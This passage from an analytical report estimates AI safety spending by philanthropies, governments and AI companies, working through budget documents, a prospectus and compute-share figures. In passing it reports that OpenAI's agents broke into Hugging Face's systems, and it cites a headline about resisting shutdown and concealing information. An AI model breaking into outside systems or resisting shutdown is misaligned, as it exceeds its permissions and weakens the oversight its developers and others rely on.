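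The starting point of $89 million is doubtful, as well as the doubling. The staff member wrote in the post that Longview gave more than twice as much in 2025 as in 2024. If it gave a little under $30 million in 2024, the two years account for almost all of the $89 million and leave almost nothing for 2018 to 2023. The website was probably out of date at the end of 2025, in which case some of the later rise came from grants made before then. The post and the website may also have covered different sets of grants.

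By November Manifund had lowered Longview's expected giving to $200 million, the target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure, because if Longview had moved $177 million by June, a $200 million total would leave only $23 million for the second half of the year. Either the first-half rise included older grants or Longview will probably beat its target, but there is no public information to show which.

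Scaling up ten months of data is safer, but it can still underestimate the year's total when giving grows during the year. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, had given about $9.1 million by 1 November. Manifund multiplied this by 12/10 to estimate $11 million for the full year. But BlueDot's total had grown by $1.18 million in the preceding 17 days, and continuing at that pace for the remaining 61 days would bring it to about $13.4 million.

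Late records can easily cause the opposite error, an undercount. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a tally of giving connected to effective altruism, estimated the 2025 grants of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, by doubling its total for the first half of the year, when its records appeared complete. It concluded that funding had fallen steadily since 2022. A commenter pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million that year, $155 million more than the doubled figure. Another commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

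The tally's author added the missing money and withdrew the conclusion that funding had declined. But the fuller figures for Open Philanthropy covered only 2024 and 2025, and the author warned that those years were no longer comparable with earlier ones. Because only the recent years were corrected, the tally now shows growth that is partly due to better data.

### A range for 2025

Several errors inflate the bulletin's $566 million total. The largest comes from counting all $85 million of the GCR Opportunities Fund, an unknown part of which has nothing to do with AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $35 million covers all its causes, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the AI part at $28 million to $31 million. Macroscopic's $30 million for 2025 is based on a forum page about the organisation and may include its other causes. The bulletin notes that some money appears in more than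 one row, as when AISTOF gives through Manifund. It also counts multi-year grants in full, which makes the total larger than one year's spending.

Other errors push the total down. The most important is the omission of Coefficient's unpublished grants, because Coefficient is the largest funder and its missing grants could exceed a small funder's whole budget. The bulletin leaves 2025 blank for the Astralis Foundation, which pools donations in Europe, although Astralis says it deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The table also omits the Future of Life Institute, which lists $7.1 million in grants for 2025, of which at least $4.3 million went to organisations that work on AI safety. It also omits the AI Safety Fund, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund pools over $10 million from companies and philanthropies and distributed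 most of it in 2024 and 2025.

The table includes these corrections where a figure exists. The low column includes only amounts that clearly concern AI and that were either stated by the funder or its staff or supported by public grant records. The high column uses the larger estimates and includes all of Astralis's first $30 million, on the assumption that it fell in 2025. AISTOF's grants through Manifund count only in Manifund's row.

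| Funder | Bulletin, $m | Low, $m | High, $m |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 324 | 409 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 28 | 31 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| AISTOF | 15 | 0 | 13 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 0 | 30 |
| Future of Life Institute | – | 4 | 7 |
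| Total | 566 | 433 | 612 |

Based on records available in November 2026, these ten funders gave or committed an estimated $430 million to $610 million to AI safety in 2025. Neither end is a strict limit. The low end would fall to about $370 million if all of Longview's money also appeared in other rows, which is unlikely. The high end excludes Coefficient's unpublished grants because nobody outside the organisation knows their size.

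The range covers the whole field, including policy work, training programmes and campaigns. The records don't give a range for research alone. Coefficient's $157 million for technical AI safety and the $10 million that Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, gave to research projects add up to $167 million, but Coefficient's part may include some work other than research. The other funders in the table don't publish a comparable split.

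## Finding AI safety money in government budgets

Foundations often publish lists of grants, but governments publish budgets by department, and AI safety is usually a small part of a department's work. A government typically announces a sum, allocates it to a department, obtains legal authority to spend it, awards contracts or grants, and reports its spending at the end of the year. Each stage has its own documents, which can give different amounts for the same money.

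### From announcement to accounts

In Britain, the first public sign of new money is usually a news release. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) confirms the additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI) that AFP reported. The allocation follows in a Budget or in a Spending Review, which sets departments' limits for several years. Parliament gives legal authority for the spending by approving each department's plans in a Main Estimate and any changes in a Supplementary Estimate late in the financial year. The department then signs contracts and grants, which appear in government procurement and grant records. Its annual report and accounts compare what it spent with what Parliament approved.

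An approved budget and a signed grant are both commitments, but the budget lets a department spend up to a limit, while the grant obliges it to pay a particular recipient.

Some figures can be traced from one document to the next. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran AISI until 2026, had a capital budget of £14,486.3 million in its Supplementary Estimate for 2025–26. Horton (2026), in *DSIT spending plans put digital government and AI at heart of reform*, reports that the next Main Estimate raised it by £722.9 million. The total, £15,209.2 million, matches the plan for 2026–27 in the annual report, DSIT (2026). The resource budget, for day-to-day spending, is £1,419.8 million when calculated from the Estimates but £1,381.5 million in the annual report. Depreciation moves to another budget category in 2026–27, which may explain some of the difference.

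A department can also add money to its budget late and then remove it. DSIT's memorandum on the Supplementary Estimate lists £15.2 million of day-to-day funding, announced in summer 2025, for the satellite company Eutelsat. Its annual report lists £15.4 million that was budgeted for Eutelsat but later reclassified as spending outside the budget. A count based only on the Supplementary Estimate would therefore include about £15 million that the final figures leave out.

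DSIT spent £15.5 billion in 2025–26, 5 percent less than the £16.4 billion Parliament had approved. Most of the gap came from items that are hard to forecast, including exchange-rate gains and losses on European programmes. In the part of the budget that Spending Reviews control, the underspend was £210.6 million out of £15,663.8 million, or 1.3 percent. The approved annual budget was therefore a fairly good guide to spending for the department as a whole. It is a weaker guide for a small unit, because a single delayed project can account for a much larger share of the unit's budget.

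DSIT's accounts record some grant costs before the cash leaves the department, so the spending reported for a year can differ from the cash paid out. British budgets also class much research funding as capital spending. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, accounted for £9.2 billion of DSIT's capital budget in 2025–26. Someone looking for researchers' salaries in the day-to-day budget could therefore miss most of the money.

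The American process has similar stages but different names. The president proposes a budget, and each agency explains its part in a budget justification. Congress grants legal authority to spend in appropriations acts, often for more or less than the president requested. An agency incurs an "obligation" when it signs a contract or grant and makes an "outlay" when it pays. Its annual financial report contains the audited accounts. The president's proposal is the easiest of these documents to mistake for an enacted budget, because it looks like one and comes first.

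*Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a 2019 talk by Michael Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on where to find US government spending data. USAspending.gov lists grants, contracts, loans and other assistance, and takes its data on prime contracts (those the government signs directly) from the Federal Procurement Data System. SAM.gov lists solicitations, which invite bids and don't yet promise anyone money. Adding a solicitation to the contract that results from it would count the same work twice. Budget data are on the agencies' own websites.

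### How much the UK institute receives

The Spending Review of June 2025 gave AISI £240 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes this as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which also pays for computing capacity and a unit that backs British AI companies. Counting the whole £2 billion as AI safety money would overstate AISI's funding more than eightfold. DSIT's annual report includes the £240 million in a £58.5 billion research and development budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30, so the money appears to cover four years, an average of £60 million a year, though the budget for any one year may be higher or lower.

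The additional £120 million brings the announced total to £360 million. HM Treasury gives no period for the new money, although the same release promises £10 million "per year" for work on AI and jobs. If the £120 million covers the same four years as the first £240 million, AISI's average funding rises to £90 million a year. If it covers only the last three, the institute gets £60 million in 2026–27 and £100 million a year after that. If it is all for one year, the institute gets £180 million that year.

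The £120 million appeared again in the Budget, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports. This is the same money at a later stage, and it still needs Parliament's approval through an Estimate. The Main Estimate for 2026–27 came out months before the Budget, so any part meant for that year would have to go into a Supplementary Estimate.

The latest accounts cover the year to 31 March 2026. The four-year period began the next day, so these accounts cannot show how much of the £240 million AISI has used. The first full-year accounts that can show this will cover 2026–27.

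The institute's spending in 2025–26 is also hard to find. The annual report's chart of expenditure and its table of main spending areas have no separate line for AISI. The table's headings include "Other Science and Research", at £440.7 million, and "Other", at £600 million, either of which is large enough to include AISI's spending. The first is due to rise to £1,603.4 million in 2026–27, and the increase alone is nearly 20 times the institute's average annual allocation. The table is also based on internal reporting and doesn't correspond directly to the department's audited statement of spending against its budget.

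The underspend on AI is also a poor guide to what AISI spent. DSIT's AI Group spent £21.3 million less capital than planned in 2025–26, which is more than a third of AISI's average yearly allocation, but the shortfall was caused by a supercomputer project. Subtracting it from AISI's funding would produce a plausible but quite wrong estimate.

A reorganisation makes the next set of accounts even harder to interpret. Computer Weekly reported that the AI Security Institute (AISI) would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and its government web page now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office. Its costs may therefore move from DSIT's accounts to another department's. Departments often restate earlier years after such a move, as DSIT did for 2021–22 to 2024–25. Without the restated figures, a transfer could look like a cut in one department and new spending in the other.

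### Separating research from the institute's other work

From the start, AISI's job has included evaluating AI systems as well as supporting research. The UK government set out both tasks in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which uses AISI's original name. HM Treasury's release on the £120 million also lists technical standards, but neither the release nor AFP's report breaks the money down by task.

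Grants to outside researchers are the easiest part to identify. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes a £5 million fund from which the AI Security Institute (AISI) awards up to £200,000 per project. AISI also says it is "mobilizing" more than £15 million in grants. That total may include other backers' money, since AISI also works through jointly backed funds such as the Alignment Project. Neither figure is a yearly amount.

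Research is harder to separate from other work inside the institute. DSIT says AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. The same people may design a new test for whether a model can help with a cyberattack, run it on a model about to be released, and advise ministers on the results. Designing the test is research, but running it repeatedly is closer to inspection, even if researchers may still find the results useful.

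Suppose, with invented figures, that such an institute spends £60 million in a year: £10 million on outside research grants, £15 million on its own research, £20 million on testing, £5 million on policy and standards, and £10 million on administration. The grants and its own research total £25 million. That is half of the £50 million spent on everything except administration, so adding half of the administrative costs brings the research figure to £30 million. If testing also counts as research, the same method gives £54 million, or 90 percent of the budget.

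An institute could publish this split without revealing anything about individual tests. Its staff would need to record how they divide their time, and it would need to state a rule for allocating administration and computing costs. Without the split, AISI's full budget is an upper limit on its own research spending, and its own payments on research grants are a lower limit.

### Comparing governments

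The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so an auditor has to separate its money from that of a much larger agency. The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for research at universities and elsewhere rather than testing models itself. NSF commits the full amount of a standard grant at the start, so its awards in one year can pay for several years of work.

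Canada's AI Safety Institute belongs to the federal innovation department but also works through research organisations, so counting both the department's transfers and those organisations' spending would count some money twice. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and helps enforce the EU's AI law, so much of what it spends on staff goes to regulation rather than research. Japan's AI Safety Institute is housed in a public information technology agency that has many other duties.

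The table lists the British amounts and the documents in which to look for the others. A blank amount means the figure still has to be confirmed in the document named, not that the government doesn't publish one.

| Body | Amount | Period | Stage | Source, or where to look |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, settlement | £240m | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Allocation | DSIT |
| UK AISI, addition | £120m | | Announced, then in the Budget | HM Treasury; Professional Security |
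| UK AISI, spending | | 2025–26 | Year-end accounts | DSIT's accounts |
| US CAISI | | | | Appropriations acts; NIST's budget justification |
| US NSF safety programmes | | | | NSF's budget justification and award records |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | | | | Innovation department's plans and results reports |
| EU AI Office | | | | EU budget; European Commission's annual activity reports |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | | | | Host agency's annual accounts |

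Knowing the missing amounts would not be enough to rank these governments by safety effort. Page warned that comparing AI spending directly between countries can mislead because government spending serves different functions in each. A regulator, a testing institute and a research funder could each cost £60 million a year but support very different amounts of research.

Financial years also start at different times: April in Britain, October for the US government and January for the EU. Some mixing of years is normal in research statistics. Britain's national research figure, for example, combines calendar years for business, financial years for government and academic years for universities. But AI safety is growing so fast that a nine-month difference between two budgets can make the later one look more generous than it is.

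### Why keyword searches fail

Few budgets have a line for AI safety, and searching a spending database for the phrase does not reliably find the money. In a 2019 talk reported by Mishra and colleagues, Page gave several reasons why such searches fail even for AI in general. Data from USAspending.gov are often missing or mislabelled, and many transactions have descriptions too brief to show whether they involve AI. Agencies may also rebrand existing programmes with AI keywords, which makes spending on AI appear to grow faster than it does. The databases may have improved since then, but a search still depends on what officials write in the description field.

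AI safety spending is harder to find because someone must also judge whether the work concerns safety. A contract described as "machine learning research services" might pay for work on deceptive models or for a better image classifier. "AI safety" might mean preventing a model from escaping human control, or using AI to prevent accidents on a building site. Names also change. The British institute was renamed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in 2025, so its funding would appear to end that year in a search for the old name.

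Missed awards and false matches can partly cancel out in a total, but they distort the trend. Suppose an agency spends $50 million a year on AI safety research, but only $20 million of it has a description that a search can find. The search also picks up $15 million of older robotics work that now carries an AI safety label, for a total of $35 million. The next year the agency relabels another $15 million programme and changes nothing else. The search total rises 43 percent to $50 million, although spending on safety research hasn't changed. That total matches what the agency actually spends on safety research, but $30 million of it is for other work.

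A broad budget label can cover many kinds of spending. For the 2026 British Budget, the trade association techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists more than £415 million for "AI security initiatives". AISI's £120 million is 29 percent of that. The rest is £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for AI-based cyber defences and £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in computer networks. A narrow definition of safety research would exclude most or all of these programmes, because they largely use AI to protect something else.

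The list also leaves out £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which Professional Security includes in its account of the Budget. The unit will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go out of control. This is AI safety work, though as described it is incident response rather than research. A search for "AI safety research" would miss it, and a search for "AI security" could either miss it or count the full amount.

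The reported sum can also depend on the name a source uses. HM Treasury announced an additional £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies, while Professional Security reports £140 million for the Sovereign AI Unit. The larger figure seems to include £80 million for buying research and development from British firms, which techUK groups with the £60 million. techUK also notes that the Budget repackaged existing money for quantum technology. Anyone tracing a programme's funding over several years has to account for such changes of name.

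Page advised checking several sources against one another. For AI safety, it makes sense to start with the bodies and programmes known to do the work, then match their budgets to individual awards and read the project descriptions. Keyword searches are useful for finding programmes that the first list missed, but they are a poor basis for estimating total spending.

### Classified and defence work

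Some government safety work will not be in any public database. In its introduction to AISI, the UK government argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require access to very sensitive knowledge. DIGIT reported that AISI would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse and with the defence ministry's science laboratory on the risks of advanced AI. Unless AISI pays for its partners' part of this work, a count of AISI's funding will leave out the cost of that part.

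Public figures for the UK intelligence agencies are too broad to show how much the agencies spend on AI safety. In its 2025 Spending Review, the government said that their budget would rise by £600 million in real terms over the review period. The announcement gives a single sum for all the agencies' work. There is no public basis for estimating what share of it would go to AI safety, and even a tenth would equal AISI's average annual allocation.

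Asking a government directly doesn't necessarily produce a spending figure. In June 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would fund research on the reliability and auditability of AI used in national security. The minister's reply (Clark 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*) opens with AI's economic promise and the government's general AI plan.

A total built from public records leaves out secret work, so it is a minimum for government spending on AI safety, provided that the public projects are correctly categorised. Adding a country's whole defence AI budget would be a much worse error than leaving out secret work, since most of that budget may go on building military systems. Even openly described defence projects can serve two purposes. For example, testing whether an autonomous drone reliably follows orders also helps make it a more effective weapon.

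Secrecy also affects comparisons. A country that tests AI models in a civilian institute will appear to spend more than one that runs the same tests in a defence laboratory. If a government moves a programme from a civilian body to a defence one, its reported spending falls even though the work continues. Analysts can show these gaps by reporting civilian, defence and intelligence spending separately and leaving the amount for classified work blank rather than entering zero.

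## Estimating what AI companies spend on their own safety research

AI companies record what they spend on their own safety research under research and development, in the same line as the cost of making models more capable. Outsiders have to estimate the safety portion from the number of people who do safety research, or from that research's share of the company's publications or compute.

### What the accounts show

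Anthropic's accounts became public when it applied to list its shares, filing a registration statement (Form S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) describes three main costs in the filing. Cost of revenue is the computing needed to run Claude, the company's AI model, for paying customers. Research and development is mostly compute for training and studying new models, plus the company's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing includes the cut that goes to resellers. An experiment on whether a model conceals its reasoning and an experiment on faster training would both fall under research and development, so the reported total would not change if Anthropic cancelled the first and spent the money on the second.

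Sorting costs by kind doesn't show how much goes to safety research either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), a draft of the prospectus put operating expenses for 2025 at $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion, or 58 percent, went on compute for both training models and running them for customers. A new US accounting rule requires listed companies to break down their expense lines in a similar way, into kinds such as pay and depreciation. If a company reported $10 billion of research and development, including $3 billion of pay, readers still wouldn't know which employees work on safety. The pay figure would be useful for estimates based on staff numbers, though, because it shows what an average research employee costs.

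Investors and reporters saw the draft in September, before the public filing. Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*, relying on Reuters' reading of the draft, reported that Anthropic called the returns on its safety investments unclear and did not disclose how much it spent on "AI research". That phrase presumably refers to safety research, since it appears in a passage on safety and the accounts cover research and development as a whole.

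Press coverage of the public filing mentions no safety figure either. Anthropic left several parts of the October version blank. On 2 November it added mainly third-quarter results and a table of contractual obligations, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). The next amendment, on 10 November, set a price range for the shares. None of these additions concerns safety spending. But reporters could have missed a figure in a footnote, so anyone who wants to cite the absence of one should first search the filing and its amendments.

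### Staff numbers times cost per person

The oldest way to estimate safety spending without relying on a company's accounts is to multiply the number of safety staff by the cost per person. For Anthropic, the only input on record is the total headcount, about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, which the blog thezvi takes from the filing. The number of safety staff and the cost per person have to be assumed. The table shows the annual estimate under a few assumptions, none of which comes from Anthropic.

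| Safety staff (share of 5,300) | $0.5m each | $1m each | $2m each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 159 (3%) | $80m | $159m | $318m |
| 318 (6%) | $159m | $318m | $636m |
| 636 (12%) | $318m | $636m | $1,272m |

The largest estimate is 16 times the smallest, and nothing in the public record rules out either. Better data on safety staff would narrow the range, but job titles don't reliably show who does safety research. A count of people with "safety" or "alignment" in their titles may include someone who spends half the week checking a product before its release, which is useful work but not research. It may also leave out an engineer who maintains the clusters that the safety team's experiments depend on.

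The cost per person depends on what the estimate includes. The narrowest measure counts only salaries. Broader ones add employer taxes, benefits, office space and any shares that staff receive. Shares can be worth far more when the company goes public than when it granted them, so two analysts can get very different costs for the same person if one uses today's price and the other uses the price at the time of the grant.

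Estimates based on staff also leave out compute, which can cost more than the people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI coding agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000 and $5.75 million. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, because list prices normally include a margin. The figures cover only coding agents, not the chips that train and test experimental models.

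Estimates based on headcount miss more spending as AI takes over more of the work. The median figure had risen by 62 percent in a single month. If a safety team of fixed size hands more of its experiments to agents every month, its spending rises but the estimate doesn't change.

### The safety share of publications

A second method uses the share of a company's published research that concerns safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* applies it to 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025), and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. The study used one of Google's Gemini language models to assign each title probabilities for three topics: safety, capabilities and other. It rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a separate curve for each company to estimate how the chance that a new publication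 was about safety had changed over time.

The rounding affects borderline cases. If the model gave a title a 45 percent chance of being about safety, 30 percent for capabilities and 25 percent for other topics, the title would not count as being about safety, even though safety was the most likely topic. Titles are also weak evidence of what a paper is about. A paper called "Improving honesty in long conversations" could describe an alignment method or a product improvement, and the abstract would often show which.

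The study found that safety's share of publications had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen at Anthropic. The fall surprised the author, who had expected Anthropic to lead the other two, given its reputation. The confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly do, so the data don't support a firm ranking.

A commenter noted that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site that the study didn't cover, which could explain the company's fall. With invented numbers, if 30 of the 86 posts in the sample were about safety, Anthropic's share would be 35 percent. Adding 20 safety posts from the other site would raise it to 50 out of 106, or 47 percent. The author accepted that the study needed a second version. He also suggested that the trend may have arisen because the staff who build products such as Claude Code started to publish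 more.

The three sources aren't equivalent either. It is easier to get a paper into an index than a post onto a company's front page, and OpenAI seems to post more selectively than Anthropic. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its safety share even if its effort on those models is the same as its rivals'. The study counts every item once, whether it took a few days or a year. The author proposes weighting papers by their number of authors, which would bring the count closer to a measure of spending.

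Companies' secrecy about capability methods can badly distort estimates of safety's share of their research. Suppose a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects of equal cost, and publishes 80 percent of the safety projects and 10 percent of the capability projects. The public sees 8 safety papers and 9 capability papers, so safety appears to make up 47 percent of the company's research when it actually makes up 10 percent. According to the study, successful capability results should appear after about six months. A commenter replied that leading companies rarely release research that improves their best models. If that is right, improving the classifier or the sample wouldn't fix the estimate, because the missing papers aren't public.

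Even when the trend in safety's share of compute is measured correctly, spending on safety may move in the opposite direction. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use cost at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. If safety's share had fallen from 12 to 6 percent, spending on safety compute would still have risen from $144 million to $356 million.

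### The safety share of compute

Compute is a large part of the cost of AI research, and companies can meter it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how it divides its own compute, how much research its AI does, and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic reported that safety received about 6 percent of its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That week, safety received about 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research.

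Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) adds that safety work here includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations. Anthropic reportedly counted dual-purpose work as capability work, which would help explain why it calls both estimates conservative. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), the company also warned that some safety research depends more on people than on compute. A company can therefore devote a much smaller share of its compute than of its staff to safety.

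The share also depends on whether the total includes idle chips. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure lists 4 percent of compute for non-capability research, 64 percent for capability research and 7 percent as idle because chips are broken, in reserve or not yet in service. Non-capability research is therefore 4 percent of all compute, 4.3 percent of compute in use (4 ÷ 93) and 5.9 percent of research compute (4 ÷ 68), so a company that wanted its share to look large would publish the last figure.

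### How news reports garbled the 12 percent

Mint, Infobae and the Business Today article on Claude's role in research correctly reported the 12 percent as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. Other outlets changed its meaning. For example, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that AI-driven research made up about 12 percent of all research compute, which describes automation and leaves out safety.

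The correct reading contains information that the EconoTimes version loses. Call the week's research compute 100 units, and suppose AI-driven research used *x* of them. Safety work received 6 units in total, including 0.12*x* within AI-driven research. Since that part can't be larger than the whole,

0.12*x* ≤ 6, so *x* ≤ 50.

If both percentages refer to the same pool, AI-driven research therefore used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute that week. If it used 20 of every 100 units, 2.4 of those 20 went to safety, and the other 80 included 3.6 for safety, or 4.5 percent. Whatever share AI-driven research used, the safety share of the remaining research is below 6 percent. Anthropic's safety work seems to have relied on AI agents more than its other research did, at least that week and by this measure.

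*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg story by Ghaffary, contains a different mistake. It reported that 6 to 12 percent of the company's computing resources, depending on the type of research, went toward "safety monitoring". The two numbers are shares of two different amounts of compute, the smaller of which is part of the larger, so they don't form a range. Safety monitoring is also a separate activity from research. Anthropic's monitors check the actions of about 30,000 AI agents on its internal systems.

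The Business Today article on the draft prospectus kept the 6 percent but described it as a share of Anthropic's computing power, without limiting it to research. Such errors change the dollar estimate substantially. Anthropic's compute cost $8.95 billion in total in the first half of 2026, and 6 percent of that is $537 million. The same percentage of the $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use is $356 million, about a third less. Applying 9 percent, the midpoint of Bloomberg's range, to the $5.93 billion gives a similar overestimate of $534 million.

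### Converting the share into dollars

Tom's Hardware reached the $5.93 billion by subtraction. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives the same starting figure from the filing, $8.95 billion of computing and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026. From it Tom's Hardware took the $2.38 billion cost of serving paying customers and up to $640 million for free access to Claude:

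$8.95 billion − $2.38 billion − $0.64 billion = $5.93 billion.

Because the amount for free access is a maximum, the remainder is a minimum. The estimate of safety compute is then

6% × $5.93 billion ≈ $356 million.

A share reported as "about 6 percent" could be anything from 5.5 to 6.5 percent, so rounding alone means this figure could be anywhere from $326 million to $385 million. The other uncertainties are larger. The 6 percent describes one week, which began almost two weeks after the half-year had ended. A large training run can take up much of a company's compute for weeks and then stop, so the safety share could change a good deal from month to month without any change in the company's priorities.

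The two amounts also cover different activities. The $5.93 billion includes Anthropic's internal use of Claude, some of which may be unrelated to AI research, such as drafting contracts. The 6 percent is a share of AI research compute only. Anthropic also rents or leases several types of chips, and if its safety researchers mostly use cheaper ones, 6 percent of chip-hours will be less than 6 percent of the cost. For example, if a chip-hour for safety work costs half as much as other chip-hours, the 6 safety hours in every 100 cost as much as 3 of the others, so safety accounts for 3/97 of the cost, or 3.1 percent.

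The table changes one assumption at a time. Apart from the first two rows, the assumptions are invented.

| Assumption | Calculation | Safety compute, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---:|
| July's share applies to the whole half-year | 6% × $5.93bn | $356m |
| Free access to Claude cost nothing | 6% × $6.57bn | $394m |
| A fifth of the $5.93bn was unrelated to AI research | 6% × $4.74bn | $285m |
| The safety share averaged 4% over the half-year | 4% × $5.93bn | $237m |
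| Dual-purpose work done mainly for safety adds 2 points | 8% × $5.93bn | $474m |
| Safety work ran on chips at half the hourly cost | 3/97 × $5.93bn | $183m |

Anthropic could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing the share for the months its accounts cover and weighting chip-hours by cost. Until then, the evidence supports an estimate of "a few hundred million dollars" better than one as precise as $356 million.

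The estimate leaves out salaries. Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the half-year, so its total costs were just under $17 billion, of which about $8 billion went on things other than compute. That $8 billion includes safety researchers' pay, along with everyone else's pay, resellers' fees and advertising. If 6 percent of the staff worked on safety and each cost $1 million a year, they would add $159 million for the half-year and bring the total to about $515 million. The 6 percent and the $1 million are both guesses, but the example suggests that a figure for compute alone could miss a large part of the cost.

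Applying the 6 percent to the largest numbers in the filing would be a mistake. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Six percent of that, $54 billion, would be a misleading figure for Anthropic's commitment to safety, because the payments run through 2045 and also cover computing for customers, and a share measured over one week in 2026 is no evidence of how the company will divide its chips in the 2030s. The net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is no better a basis, since about $94.3 billion of it came from a non-cash accounting charge.

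Even with these doubts, the estimate is large enough to affect any total of AI safety spending. Half a year of safety compute at one company may have cost more than twice the $167 million that Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences reported for technical research in all of 2025. The compute estimate is about 11 times the $32 million that the 2023 funding overview estimated for all companies' safety teams. Part of that difference comes from growth and part from counting compute, so a figure from 2023 can't be used to estimate company spending today.

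### What other companies disclose

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update reports staff time. Documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company, according to the update. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Relying on a single week is risky because a sample from June would have missed most of the change.

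A growth rate can't be converted into a share or a sum of money without a starting level. If safety and alignment took up 5 percent of research time in January, a 77 percent rise would bring the share to 8.5 percent by September with the other areas constant, but the share would stay at 5 percent if they also grew by 77 percent. OpenAI attributes the rise both to new hires and to existing researchers who moved into safety. A new hire adds to the company's total research spending, while a transfer moves existing spending to safety, which is still a real increase for safety. Neither hires nor transfers show how much compute the safety teams received, which someone would need to know to check the company's 2023 pledge of 20 percent.

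Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to much larger businesses, so an analyst estimating their safety spending from accounts first has to separate AI research from the parent company's other research and development, such as work on phones, headsets or advertising systems. For Google DeepMind, the publications index at least allows a rough count of papers. The publication study left out Meta and several others because their research was harder to collect in one place and the study's author thought them less important.

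### Measures that would fill the gap

Companies could supply better figures without disclosing their full accounts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group GovAI, proposes 14 measures for tracking the automation of AI research. Three of them would also help to estimate safety spending: the number and seniority of researchers, the distribution of compute among research activities, and the capital share (compute as a percentage of all spending on AI research). The paper describes all three as relatively straightforward to track, though companies would first need a system for classifying how they use compute.

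The capital share is what connects an estimate based on compute with one based on staff. If *k* is the capital share, *c* is safety's share of research compute and *p* is its share of all other research costs, mostly pay, then safety's share of research spending is

*kc* + (1 − *k*)*p*.

If a company spends 70 percent of its research budget on compute, and devotes 6 percent of that compute and 15 percent of the rest of the budget to safety, then safety receives 8.7 percent of the total (4.2 + 4.5). On a research budget of $10 billion, that is $870 million. Applying the 6 percent compute figure to the whole budget would give $600 million. The gap would be wider at a company that spent a larger share of its budget on staff.

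The formula also helps assess the one-third target that Bengio and colleagues proposed. If capital makes up 70 percent of a company's research spending and safety gets 6 percent of its compute, safety would need about 97 percent of the remaining research spending to reach a third. Hiring more safety researchers could not plausibly make up for so small a share of compute, though a broader definition of safety research could.

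Chan and colleagues expect some companies to consider these figures commercially sensitive. They suggest that governments collect the compute distribution and the capital share in confidence, and perhaps publish only industry totals. That would protect trade secrets and still show whether safety research was keeping pace overall, but it could hide changes at individual companies. If three companies of equal size gave safety 2, 6 and 10 percent of their research compute, the published figure would be 6 percent. It would still be 6 percent if the first company cut its share to zero and the third raised its share to 12.

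## How the same money is counted more than once

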